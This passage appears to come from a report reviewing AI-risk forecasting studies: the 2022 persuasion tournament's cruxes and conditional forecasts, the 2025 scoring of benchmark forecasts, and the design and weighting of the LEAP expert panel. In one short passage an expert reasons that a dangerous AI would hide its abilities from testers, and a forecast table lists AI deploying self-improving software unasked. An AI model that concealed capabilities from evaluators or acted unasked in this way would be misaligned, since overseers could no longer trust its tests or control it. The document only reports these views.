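| Chance of catastrophe after yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe after no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

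A "yes" would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would bring them closer. To average the two gaps, the study used a 22.2% chance of "yes", a compromise between the two forecasts. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

This is about 1 point (4.6%) less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, which is the reduction on their logarithmic measure. They seem to have calculated their expected gap of 21.48 points by applying that percentage to the 22.7 points. By either measure, the best crux was expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement.

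Even that narrowing depends on using the compromise probability of a "yes". With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a "yes" is, which leads Blake, but not Yael, to think that Yael will probably be reassured.

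The experts also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Five would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points, but one, with the alias Ume, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a dangerous system with these abilities would probably hide them from testers, so a system that showed them would probably be safe.

Apart from this shared crux, different questions mattered to the two groups. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the experts, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. This would make no difference to the median skeptic, so learning the answer was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. For the skeptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030. Participants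 probably took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable but leaves open what that evidence would be.

### Forecasts for 2030

The groups agreed about some near-term developments and disagreed sharply about others.

| Event by 2030 | Median skeptic | Median worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% |
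| AI is responsible for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 25% |
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% |
| AI, without being asked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 2% | 10% |
| Testers find the dangerous abilities described above (hour-long forecast) | 1% | 25% |
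| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10% | 80% |

The skeptics were slightly more optimistic than the experts about coding and mathematics. But they were much more doubtful about sudden leaps in efficiency and AI autonomously improving AI, which are the events in the table closest to AI-driven acceleration.

The two groups disagreed even more clearly about economic growth. The median expert gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the median skeptic gave a 2% chance. The highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, below the lowest among the experts, which was 15%.

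For the experts, the question about explosive growth was the most informative in the study, but participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. An expert with the alias Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with such growth and about 14% without it, reasoning that the growth would show AI had become very powerful. Another, Stella, put it at 1% with the growth and about 20% without. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took a "yes" to mean that people had learned to control powerful AI.

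### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These were human extinction, a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in the median country's life satisfaction from about 5.7 to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Median skeptic | Median worried expert |
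|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The last row comes from the participants' median forecasts that *none* of these outcomes would happen, which were 70% and 60%. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%, which can happen because each is a separate median.

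80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from this that even some skeptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". That is true, but the outcomes counted include a miserable world in which billions of people are still alive. Much of the agreement comes from this broader definition. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the experts' final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was less than five times the skeptics' by 2100 and 1.3 times over the full thousand years. The survey did not ask about extinction alone over the longer period, so it is unclear whether the groups would have agreed about that too.

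### Is the dispute about speed?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans and how well society would respond. They also point to disagreements about whether AI would develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

The forecasts are good evidence that the two groups disagreed about speed. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median expert 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median expert said 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never. The skeptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks could take a long time and that robotics would lag behind. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but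 not be widely used, compared with the experts' 4%. The experts expected AI to speed up its own development and thought it could act through people and computers without robots.

The 405-year difference may partly reflect different readings of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that served their interests, or gradually became AIs themselves.

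The conditional forecasts are a better test of whether the dispute is mainly about speed. If it were, the two groups should come much closer once both assume very fast progress, but they come only somewhat closer.

| Assumed event | Skeptics' median chance of catastrophe | Worried experts' median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed falls 100-fold within a month | 0.3% | 32% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 0.21% | 30% |
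| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 0.5% | 26% |

Even in these cases, the experts' medians are at least 50 times as high as the skeptics'. The first two rows are ten-minute forecasts, and nobody forecast what would follow if several of these things happened together. Still, the forecasts suggest that speed explains only part of the disagreement about this century. Beliefs about AI's goals seem to matter at least as much. The median expert gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.02%.

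The evidence about society's response is mixed. Skeptics argued that people would notice the danger and act. Yet in the quick forecasts, the experts were far more confident than the skeptics that the United States would require testing. They also gave a 65% chance that it would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies, against the skeptics' 15%. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question about five of the 12, the skeptics gave the higher probability, 50% against the experts' 36%. The experts may also have expected new laws but doubted that they would work.

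Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The skeptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the experts thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the experts started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Each group could see the weaknesses in its own reasoning but still relied on it.

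### Weaknesses of the study

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence about forecasters or AI experts in general. With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance. When the researchers resampled the participants, the skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

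The conditional forecasts were unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030. After about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from raising the forecast of catastrophe to lowering it. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The experts often said particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of regulation or the growing attention to AI risk.

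A single question is unlikely to settle most of the dispute. If both sides expected the same event to settle it and agreed on how likely that event was, their views would already be closer. There may still be better cruxes that nobody thought of, and several events together might resolve more of the disagreement than any one of them.

Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030, and some of the answers should barely change the participants' forecasts of catastrophe. One question asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that the AI supplied key pieces of the solution. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The experts' median was 20%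 if AI solved one and about 24% if it did not.

The best crux should matter more, but the "no" that would bring the two sides closer cannot come before the end of 2030.

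## How the 2022 forecasts were scored in 2025

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions had much earlier deadlines, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. That September, Simas Kučinskas and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute now counts 172 questions in the tournament, compared with Clancy's 59, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

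### Four tests of AI

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four tests. "Experts" here means specialists in the subject of the question, which for these tests is AI.

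| Test | What it measures | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Answering multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Writing proofs at the level of a gold medallist | 8.6% | 2.3% |
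| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the first three tests, participants forecast the best score that any AI system would reach. The percentages presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. If so, the experts did well on QuALITY, where their 43.5% means the result was only slightly above the score they thought AI had an even chance of reaching. Their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, but events with a one-in-four or one-in-five chance are common. The superforecasters' 7.2% and 9.3% are harder to explain by bad luck, especially together.

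The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. In this yearly contest, high-school students get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems a day. Human graders mark each proof out of seven. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver, but they needed days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold, working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

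The median superforecaster predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030. These forecasts, made less than three years before the event, were ten and five years too late.

It was partly luck that AI won gold in 2025 and not later. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. One more hard problem might have delayed the medal until 2026, but forecasts centred on 2030 or 2035 would have been only slightly more accurate.

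### Earlier warnings

Earlier forecasts for two of these tests, MATH and MMLU, had also been far too low. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, and the best system reached 67.5%. The tournament's participants could have known these results, which came out about four months before it closed, but they still underestimated the scores on both tests.

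AI specialists do not always forecast AI better than superforecasters do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in Steinhardt's contests the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes both groups' forecasts in those contests as systematically too low.

Across all the questions in an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, Open Philanthropy found no evidence that the forecasts leaned towards slow or fast progress. It checked where each result fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts lean neither way, about a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. But in forecasts made from 2025 on, superforecasters again underestimated AI more than the experts did, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent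 AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### Accuracy across all the subjects

Across all 38 questions, the experts' lead disappears. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between an average participant and one who beats 57% of the others.

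Both groups expected climate technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off in the two cases the institute describes. This probably helps explain why the experts' lead on AI did not carry over.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
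| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed, or experts may generally expect their own field to advance quickly. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

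Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If scores followed a bell curve, the typical member of the public would be at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have done well on such questions but been badly wrong about the four AI tests. A good average score over the 38 questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast a period of rapid change.

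Extending a trend has occasionally worked well for AI, even when the trend had only two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that in 2020 the researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. By November 2026, that forecast looked too cautious.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which would beat about 84% of individuals if their accuracy followed a bell curve. Weak evidence suggests that these medians also beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat the trend.

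To see why a median helps, suppose five people give an event chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 60%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores average about 0.09, mostly because of the two high forecasts. The median forecast of 5% scores 0.0025. Over many questions, different people make the wild guesses, and most of these guesses have little effect on the median. The median does not help when most people are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

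### How strongly the AI results favour the experts

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an event supports one view over another. It is the probability of the event under the first view divided by its probability under the second. For MATH, the ratio is 21.4 / 9.3, or about 2.3 in the experts' favour. It is about 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad.

A reader who initially considered the experts' and superforecasters' pictures of AI progress equally likely should favour the experts' picture by 2.3 to 1 after the MATH result alone, a probability of about 70%. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, or more than 98%.

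Multiplying the probabilities of the four results leads to a far too confident conclusion. It is correct only if the results are independent under each view, so that learning the MATH score would not change anyone's forecast for the Olympiad. But all four results depend on how fast AI is improving in general. The computing power and better training methods that developers used to raise scores on one test also raised scores on the others. Anyone who had heard in 2022 that AI would soon master MATH would have raised their forecasts for the other three tests.

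A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI progress can be either fast or slow. Both groups agree that each test has an 80% chance of a high result if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. They disagree only about how likely fast progress is. The experts say 25% and the superforecasters say 6%. The experts' forecast for any one test is then

0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 23.75%

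and the superforecasters' is 9.5%, close to the real averages of 24.6% and 9.7%.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High result on one test | 23.75% | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| High results on all four, treated as independent | 0.32% | 0.008% | 39 |
| High results on all four, calculated correctly | 10.2% | 2.5% | 4.2 |

The correct figure for the experts is 0.25 × 0.80⁴ plus a tiny contribution from the slow case. Even with a hundred more tests, the ratio cannot rise above 25 / 6, or about 4.2, because a few high results are enough to show that progress is fast, and the groups differed only in how likely they had thought fast progress was. A ratio of 4.2 would move an undecided reader from 50% to about 81%.

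I chose these percentages for simplicity, and real progress has more than two speeds. The groups might also have disagreed about how well AI would do on particular tests at a given speed, which would make the combined evidence stronger. Still, the true ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

The Olympiad question asked for the year of the first gold medal. It needs a separate correction because it could resolve by 2025 only if AI had already won. If AI had kept failing, the question would still have been open, and nobody would have lost points for expecting a medal too soon. On questions like this, errors from expecting progress too late show up before errors from expecting it too soon. The three benchmark questions do not have this problem because they had fixed deadlines. Without the Olympiad question, even the inflated product falls from 65 to about 17.

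The experts' figures may also come from very few people, since Hadshar counts fewer than ten AI specialists on some of the tournament's other AI questions. If similar numbers answered the questions about the four tests, one or two different specialists could have changed the ratios noticeably. The institute selected these four results for its summary from a larger set of resolved AI questions, and the most striking results are not necessarily typical.

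### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Participants who predicted real events more accurately did not tend to give lower risks, which weakens one argument for siding with the less worried participants. In 2022, people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts had tended to give lower risks, which might have meant that better judges saw less danger. The superforecasters' misses on AI also do not show that they were wrong about extinction, because none of the resolved questions tested their belief that people will keep control of AI. They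 could be right about that even though they misjudged how soon AI would win a mathematics medal.

Accuracy and beliefs about risk may still be related despite this result. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak one. The accuracy scores are also noisy, because they come from only 38 questions and nobody had to answer all of them. This noise pulls any measured correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk towards zero.

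The scores combine AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting those may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting AI. The experts were more worried about AI than the other group, and their forecasts on the four AI tests were also closer to the actual results. That is a reason to take their view of AI's speed more seriously, but the two groups differed in many other ways, and one of them was probably tiny.

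This evidence covers less than three years, while the risk forecasts run to 2100. The next large batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, includes US spending on computer research and development, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy from software and information services. Those answers will test whether faster progress on benchmarks has reached the wider economy, where the superforecasters most doubted rapid change.

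## How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is built

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to avoid the problems of the 2022 tournament, which had very few AI specialists on some questions, let participants skip many questions and lost about half of its experts before the end. LEAP has far more AI specialists, and the institute asks them to answer all or nearly all of the questions. The institute also dropped teams and debate, which had settled little in the tournament. Panelists forecast alone, explain their reasons in writing and get a new survey about once a month. Murphy and colleagues, who set out the design, plan to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions yearly to find out whether the same people change their minds.

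### Finding the experts

The institute wanted the kind of people whom policymakers would consult about AI, and it drew up lists for four groups.

| Group | Main sources of names | Names on the lists | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | The most-cited AI researchers; lead authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8%) |
| Economists | The most-cited authors on growth and technology; a standing panel of prominent US economists; people at conferences on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 (9%) |
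| Industry | People credited on leading AI models; technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million | 1,640 | 57 (3%) |
| Policy | Research staff at 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes | 881 | 96 (11%) |

The original lists had 1,773 names. The institute extended them to 4,013 to get enough respondents, and about 7% of the people on the extended lists completed at least one survey.

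LEAP's usual count is 339 experts, 59 more than in the table. Most of those 59 probably came through recommendations. The institute asked the people it invited to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. It also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined.

After enrollment, the institute regrouped people by current job, so a well-known academic who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. The final panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Only 20 of the 339 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The small number matters for questions about AI speeding up AI research, because most of the direct evidence is inside a few companies.

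The other two groups were much easier to recruit. Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 took part. The 1,400 members of the public came mostly from about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted weeks, so they are probably more diligent than the average American. The first round of invitations brought in too few older Republicans and too few people without a college degree, so the institute recruited more of both.

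### Surveys, pay and prizes

Each survey has five or six questions. Respondents read some background, usually including a past value of whatever they are forecasting, and then type in their forecasts or drag points on a chart. The ninth survey closed on 10 June 2026, so the surveys have come roughly every six weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes that ninth survey.

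An expert who completes 12 surveys earns $2,000, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, which works out to about $227 an hour for the expert and $56 for the superforecaster. Superforecasters also wrote more, with 47% of their explanations running past 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page, even to look something up, so the real times were probably longer. Still, differences between the two groups' forecasts could partly come from effort rather than knowledge.

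On top of this pay, the institute offers prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. Questions differ in difficulty and units, so it puts the scores on a common scale before adding them up. Answering a hard question can never reduce a person's chance of a prize, so people gain no advantage by skipping one.

Good explanations can also win prizes, such as ten of $200 each in the first survey. People and language models judge the explanations by criteria that the institute keeps secret, so that nobody can write to please the judges. Participants wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, including more than 600,000 by experts and superforecasters.

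The institute removed two experts and 35 members of the public who had averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per explanation. It did not remove anyone for speed alone, because several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. It also dropped one question, about AI in school lessons, after finding that respondents had understood it in opposite ways.

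Giving everyone the same background saves time, but it can pull all the forecasts towards the same number. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters because combining forecasts works best when the forecasters' errors are independent. The background figures can also be out of date. Before forecasting what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, respondents saw a starting value of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the institute now uses its midpoint, 4.1%. Some respondents might have forecast a higher share if they had seen 4.1% instead.

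### What reweighting can repair

The experts who replied differed from those invited. In the first survey, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute defined these ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had funding links to the movement. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The top labs were the ten organisations behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train.

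To correct for this, the institute used *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling that counts some people's answers more heavily than others'. To lower the share of experts with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 14%, it gave each expert with such ties a weight of 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5, and every other expert a weight of 0.86 / 0.72, or about 1.19. It then raised the share of lab employees from 8% to 18% by multiplying their weights by 0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25 and everyone else's by 0.82 / 0.92, or about 0.89.

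The lab step usually disturbs the first correction because the two characteristics overlap. The method therefore cycles through all the characteristics until the shares stop changing. The institute also adjusted for age, experience, gender, continent and education, and gave each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight.

| | Target | Respondents before weighting | Respondents after weighting |
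|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The published medians use these weights. A weighted median is the value with half of the total weight below it. Tests of whether two groups' forecasts differ significantly do not use the weights. Superforecasters are not assigned weights.

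The weights made little difference. In each of the first three surveys, the typical change in the experts' median was zero. The largest change was 0.38 standard deviations of the experts' forecasts, on a question about AI in science. This is fairly good evidence that having twice the intended share of people with ties to effective altruism did not drive the results.

It is weaker evidence that the experts who replied think like those who did not. Suppose that the institute invites 200 lab employees, and that half of them expect rapid progress but are too busy to answer many surveys. If three of that half reply and six of the other half do, only a third of the lab employees who take part expect rapid progress, rather than half. Raking can more than double the weight of all nine, but the share who expect rapid progress stays at a third. The method corrects the total weight given to lab employees,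 but it assumes that those who replied are typical of the rest.

About 93% of the listed experts are missing from the panel, so this kind of error could be large, and its direction is unknown. For example, people who enjoy forecasting may be more likely to join, and the institute had no way to weight for that.

Weighting also reduces precision somewhat, because a few people's answers count for more. By a standard approximation, the lab correction alone makes 100 experts about as informative as 88 with equal weights. The targets come from the institute's original lists, so someone who thought that economists should count for less than a quarter, or that lab employees should count for more, would want different weights.

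### Dropout

Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. This seems inconsistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports 277 experts in the second survey. A 23% fall would mean about 360 experts completed the first, but only 339 completed any of the first three, so the fall is very unlikely to have been more than 18%. The 23% may describe all participants together. The second survey had 1,357 participants, so the first would have had about 1,760, which is possible.

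After that, dropout slowed. Expert completions fell by 4% between the second and third surveys, with declines ranging from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy experts. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. That is at least two-thirds of those who took the first survey, a higher retention rate than the tournament had among its experts over four months.

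If the people who leave have different views from those who stay, the panel's median can move even if nobody changes their mind. For the repeated question, the institute avoided this problem by comparing each person's two answers. It still cannot tell how the people who left would have answered the second time.

### Separating doubt from disagreement

LEAP's *pooled distribution* combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts, and a short calculation then separates the two.

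The institute fits a smooth probability curve to the three values in each expert's quantile forecast, then averages the curves using the survey weights. The averaged curve is the distribution of outcomes you would get by picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome at random from that expert's curve.

The spread of the pooled distribution splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

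Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. Their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, are 25 and 225, and average 125. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. Adding this to the average gives a total variance of 225, or a standard deviation of 15 points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 56% of the total variance, and disagreement between them accounts for 44%.

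The real forecasts for 2030 show a similar pattern. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. This is wider than either the range of the experts' central forecasts or the typical expert's own range because it includes both kinds of spread. The pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement among them for 47%, equivalent to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. These do not sum to 22 because standard deviations combine by adding their squares.

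For 2025 the standard deviation was 5.7 points, with 65% of the variance coming from the experts' own uncertainty. So between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts, the experts' uncertainty grew about 3.5-fold and the disagreement among them about 4.5-fold. Across all the questions where the variance can be split this way, 49% comes from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

These percentages depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves. The institute uses one family of curves for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as a share of work hours, and another for quantities with a limit on one side only. Each expert gives three values, which don't show how their beliefs are spread within the lowest and highest quarters. The shape there comes from the curve, and the variance is sensitive to extreme values. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from experts understanding the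 question differently.

The pooled distribution describes the experts' beliefs and isn't necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging distributions this way can give misleading probabilities even when each expert is well calibrated, meaning that events an expert calls 25% likely happen about 25% of the time.

### The three scenarios

The first survey also asked about AI progress as a whole, using three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. The institute has reused them in later studies. The main differences between the descriptions are as follows.

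| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes quick but incremental advances | Does years of research in days, weeks or months and produces revolutionary technologies |
| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Is at least as good as any human freelancer |
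| Writing | Writes decent short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting | Writes novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Writes novels that could win a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Office work | Does well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Manages projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company or film studio like a very good chief executive |
| Driving | Cannot drive everywhere a person can | Can drive anywhere a person can | Also drives off-road and is 99.9% safer than human drivers |
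| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home, as fast as most people | Do this anywhere in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

Participants were told that progress might be slow in some of these areas and fast in others, and were asked to choose the scenario that matched best overall. If AI fit the rapid scenario in software but household robots still fit the slow one, participants would have to decide which mattered more. The slow and rapid scenarios also cover outcomes more extreme than the ones they describe. For example, "slow" would still have been the best match if AI had stopped improving in 2025.

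### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

Nobody outside the panel can measure which scenario has come true, so the institute will have the panelists resolve the question. In December 2030, it will ask them which scenario best matches the progress by then. The survey asked respondents to forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. On average, the experts forecast 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about 49% for moderate.

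When the institute published these results in November 2025, the white paper and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the vote shares as probabilities. The post said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. A commenter objected that this left out the words "best match", and then that the numbers did not seem to be probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean they have a 55% chance of winning.

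An example with three hypothetical experts shows how much the two readings can differ. To simplify the arithmetic, the example groups slow and moderate progress together as "not rapid".

| | Chance that progress is rapid | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it is | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it is not | Expected share choosing "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Bill | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
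| Carol | 0% | – | 23% | 23% |

Anna's expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%. She gives rapid progress only a 10% chance, but she expects some panelists to call progress rapid even if it is not. Bill gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and Carol is certain that it will not happen, yet all three would give the same answer to the survey. A vote share equals a probability only in special cases, such as when the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right whatever happens.

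Even 23% is the best answer only if forecasts are scored by squared error, which is how the institute scores single-number forecasts like these. Forecasters minimise their average squared error by reporting the mean of the possible results. Anna might reasonably have given the most likely result instead, which is 15%, and Bill might have said 4%. Probably few people worked through this in the middle of a survey, with a long description of three possible worlds between the question and the answer. Many may have simply given their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading the question.

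The institute accepted the criticism and within weeks had changed both texts to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording correctly describes the question, but it is still unclear which question people had in mind when they answered. The 23% is probably a mixture of forecasts of panelists' votes and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions, so it can't be treated as a precise estimate of either. Most of the panel's other questions in the first three surveys have outside measurements, so the problem does not affect them.

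The panel expected to vote differs from the one described in the survey. Survey respondents read that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy experts, but the panel that formed has about half that share of computer scientists and twice that share of economists. If this panel changes too much or no longer exists in 2030, the institute plans to recruit a new one with the proportions in the survey.

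The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, since it can count them and reward accurate forecasters. But the same survey asked directly how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, with no plan to score the answers and prizes only for good explanations. The institute could have asked for each person's own probability of rapid progress in the same way, alongside the scored question about votes.

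In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If the 2025 question had similarly asked for the chance that a majority would choose "rapid", Anna would have answered 10%, Bill 25% and Carol 0%, which are their real beliefs. This wording works as long as forecasters trust the majority to be right, a much weaker assumption than unanimity. In the ninth survey, the institute asked for forecasts conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios. Those forecasts do not depend on a vote, but they still depend on what each person counts as rapid.

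## The panel's forecasts of AI capability, checked against events

By December 2026, AI had passed some capability levels that LEAP's median expert had not expected until 2030 or later. The biggest surprises were in mathematics.

### FrontierMath

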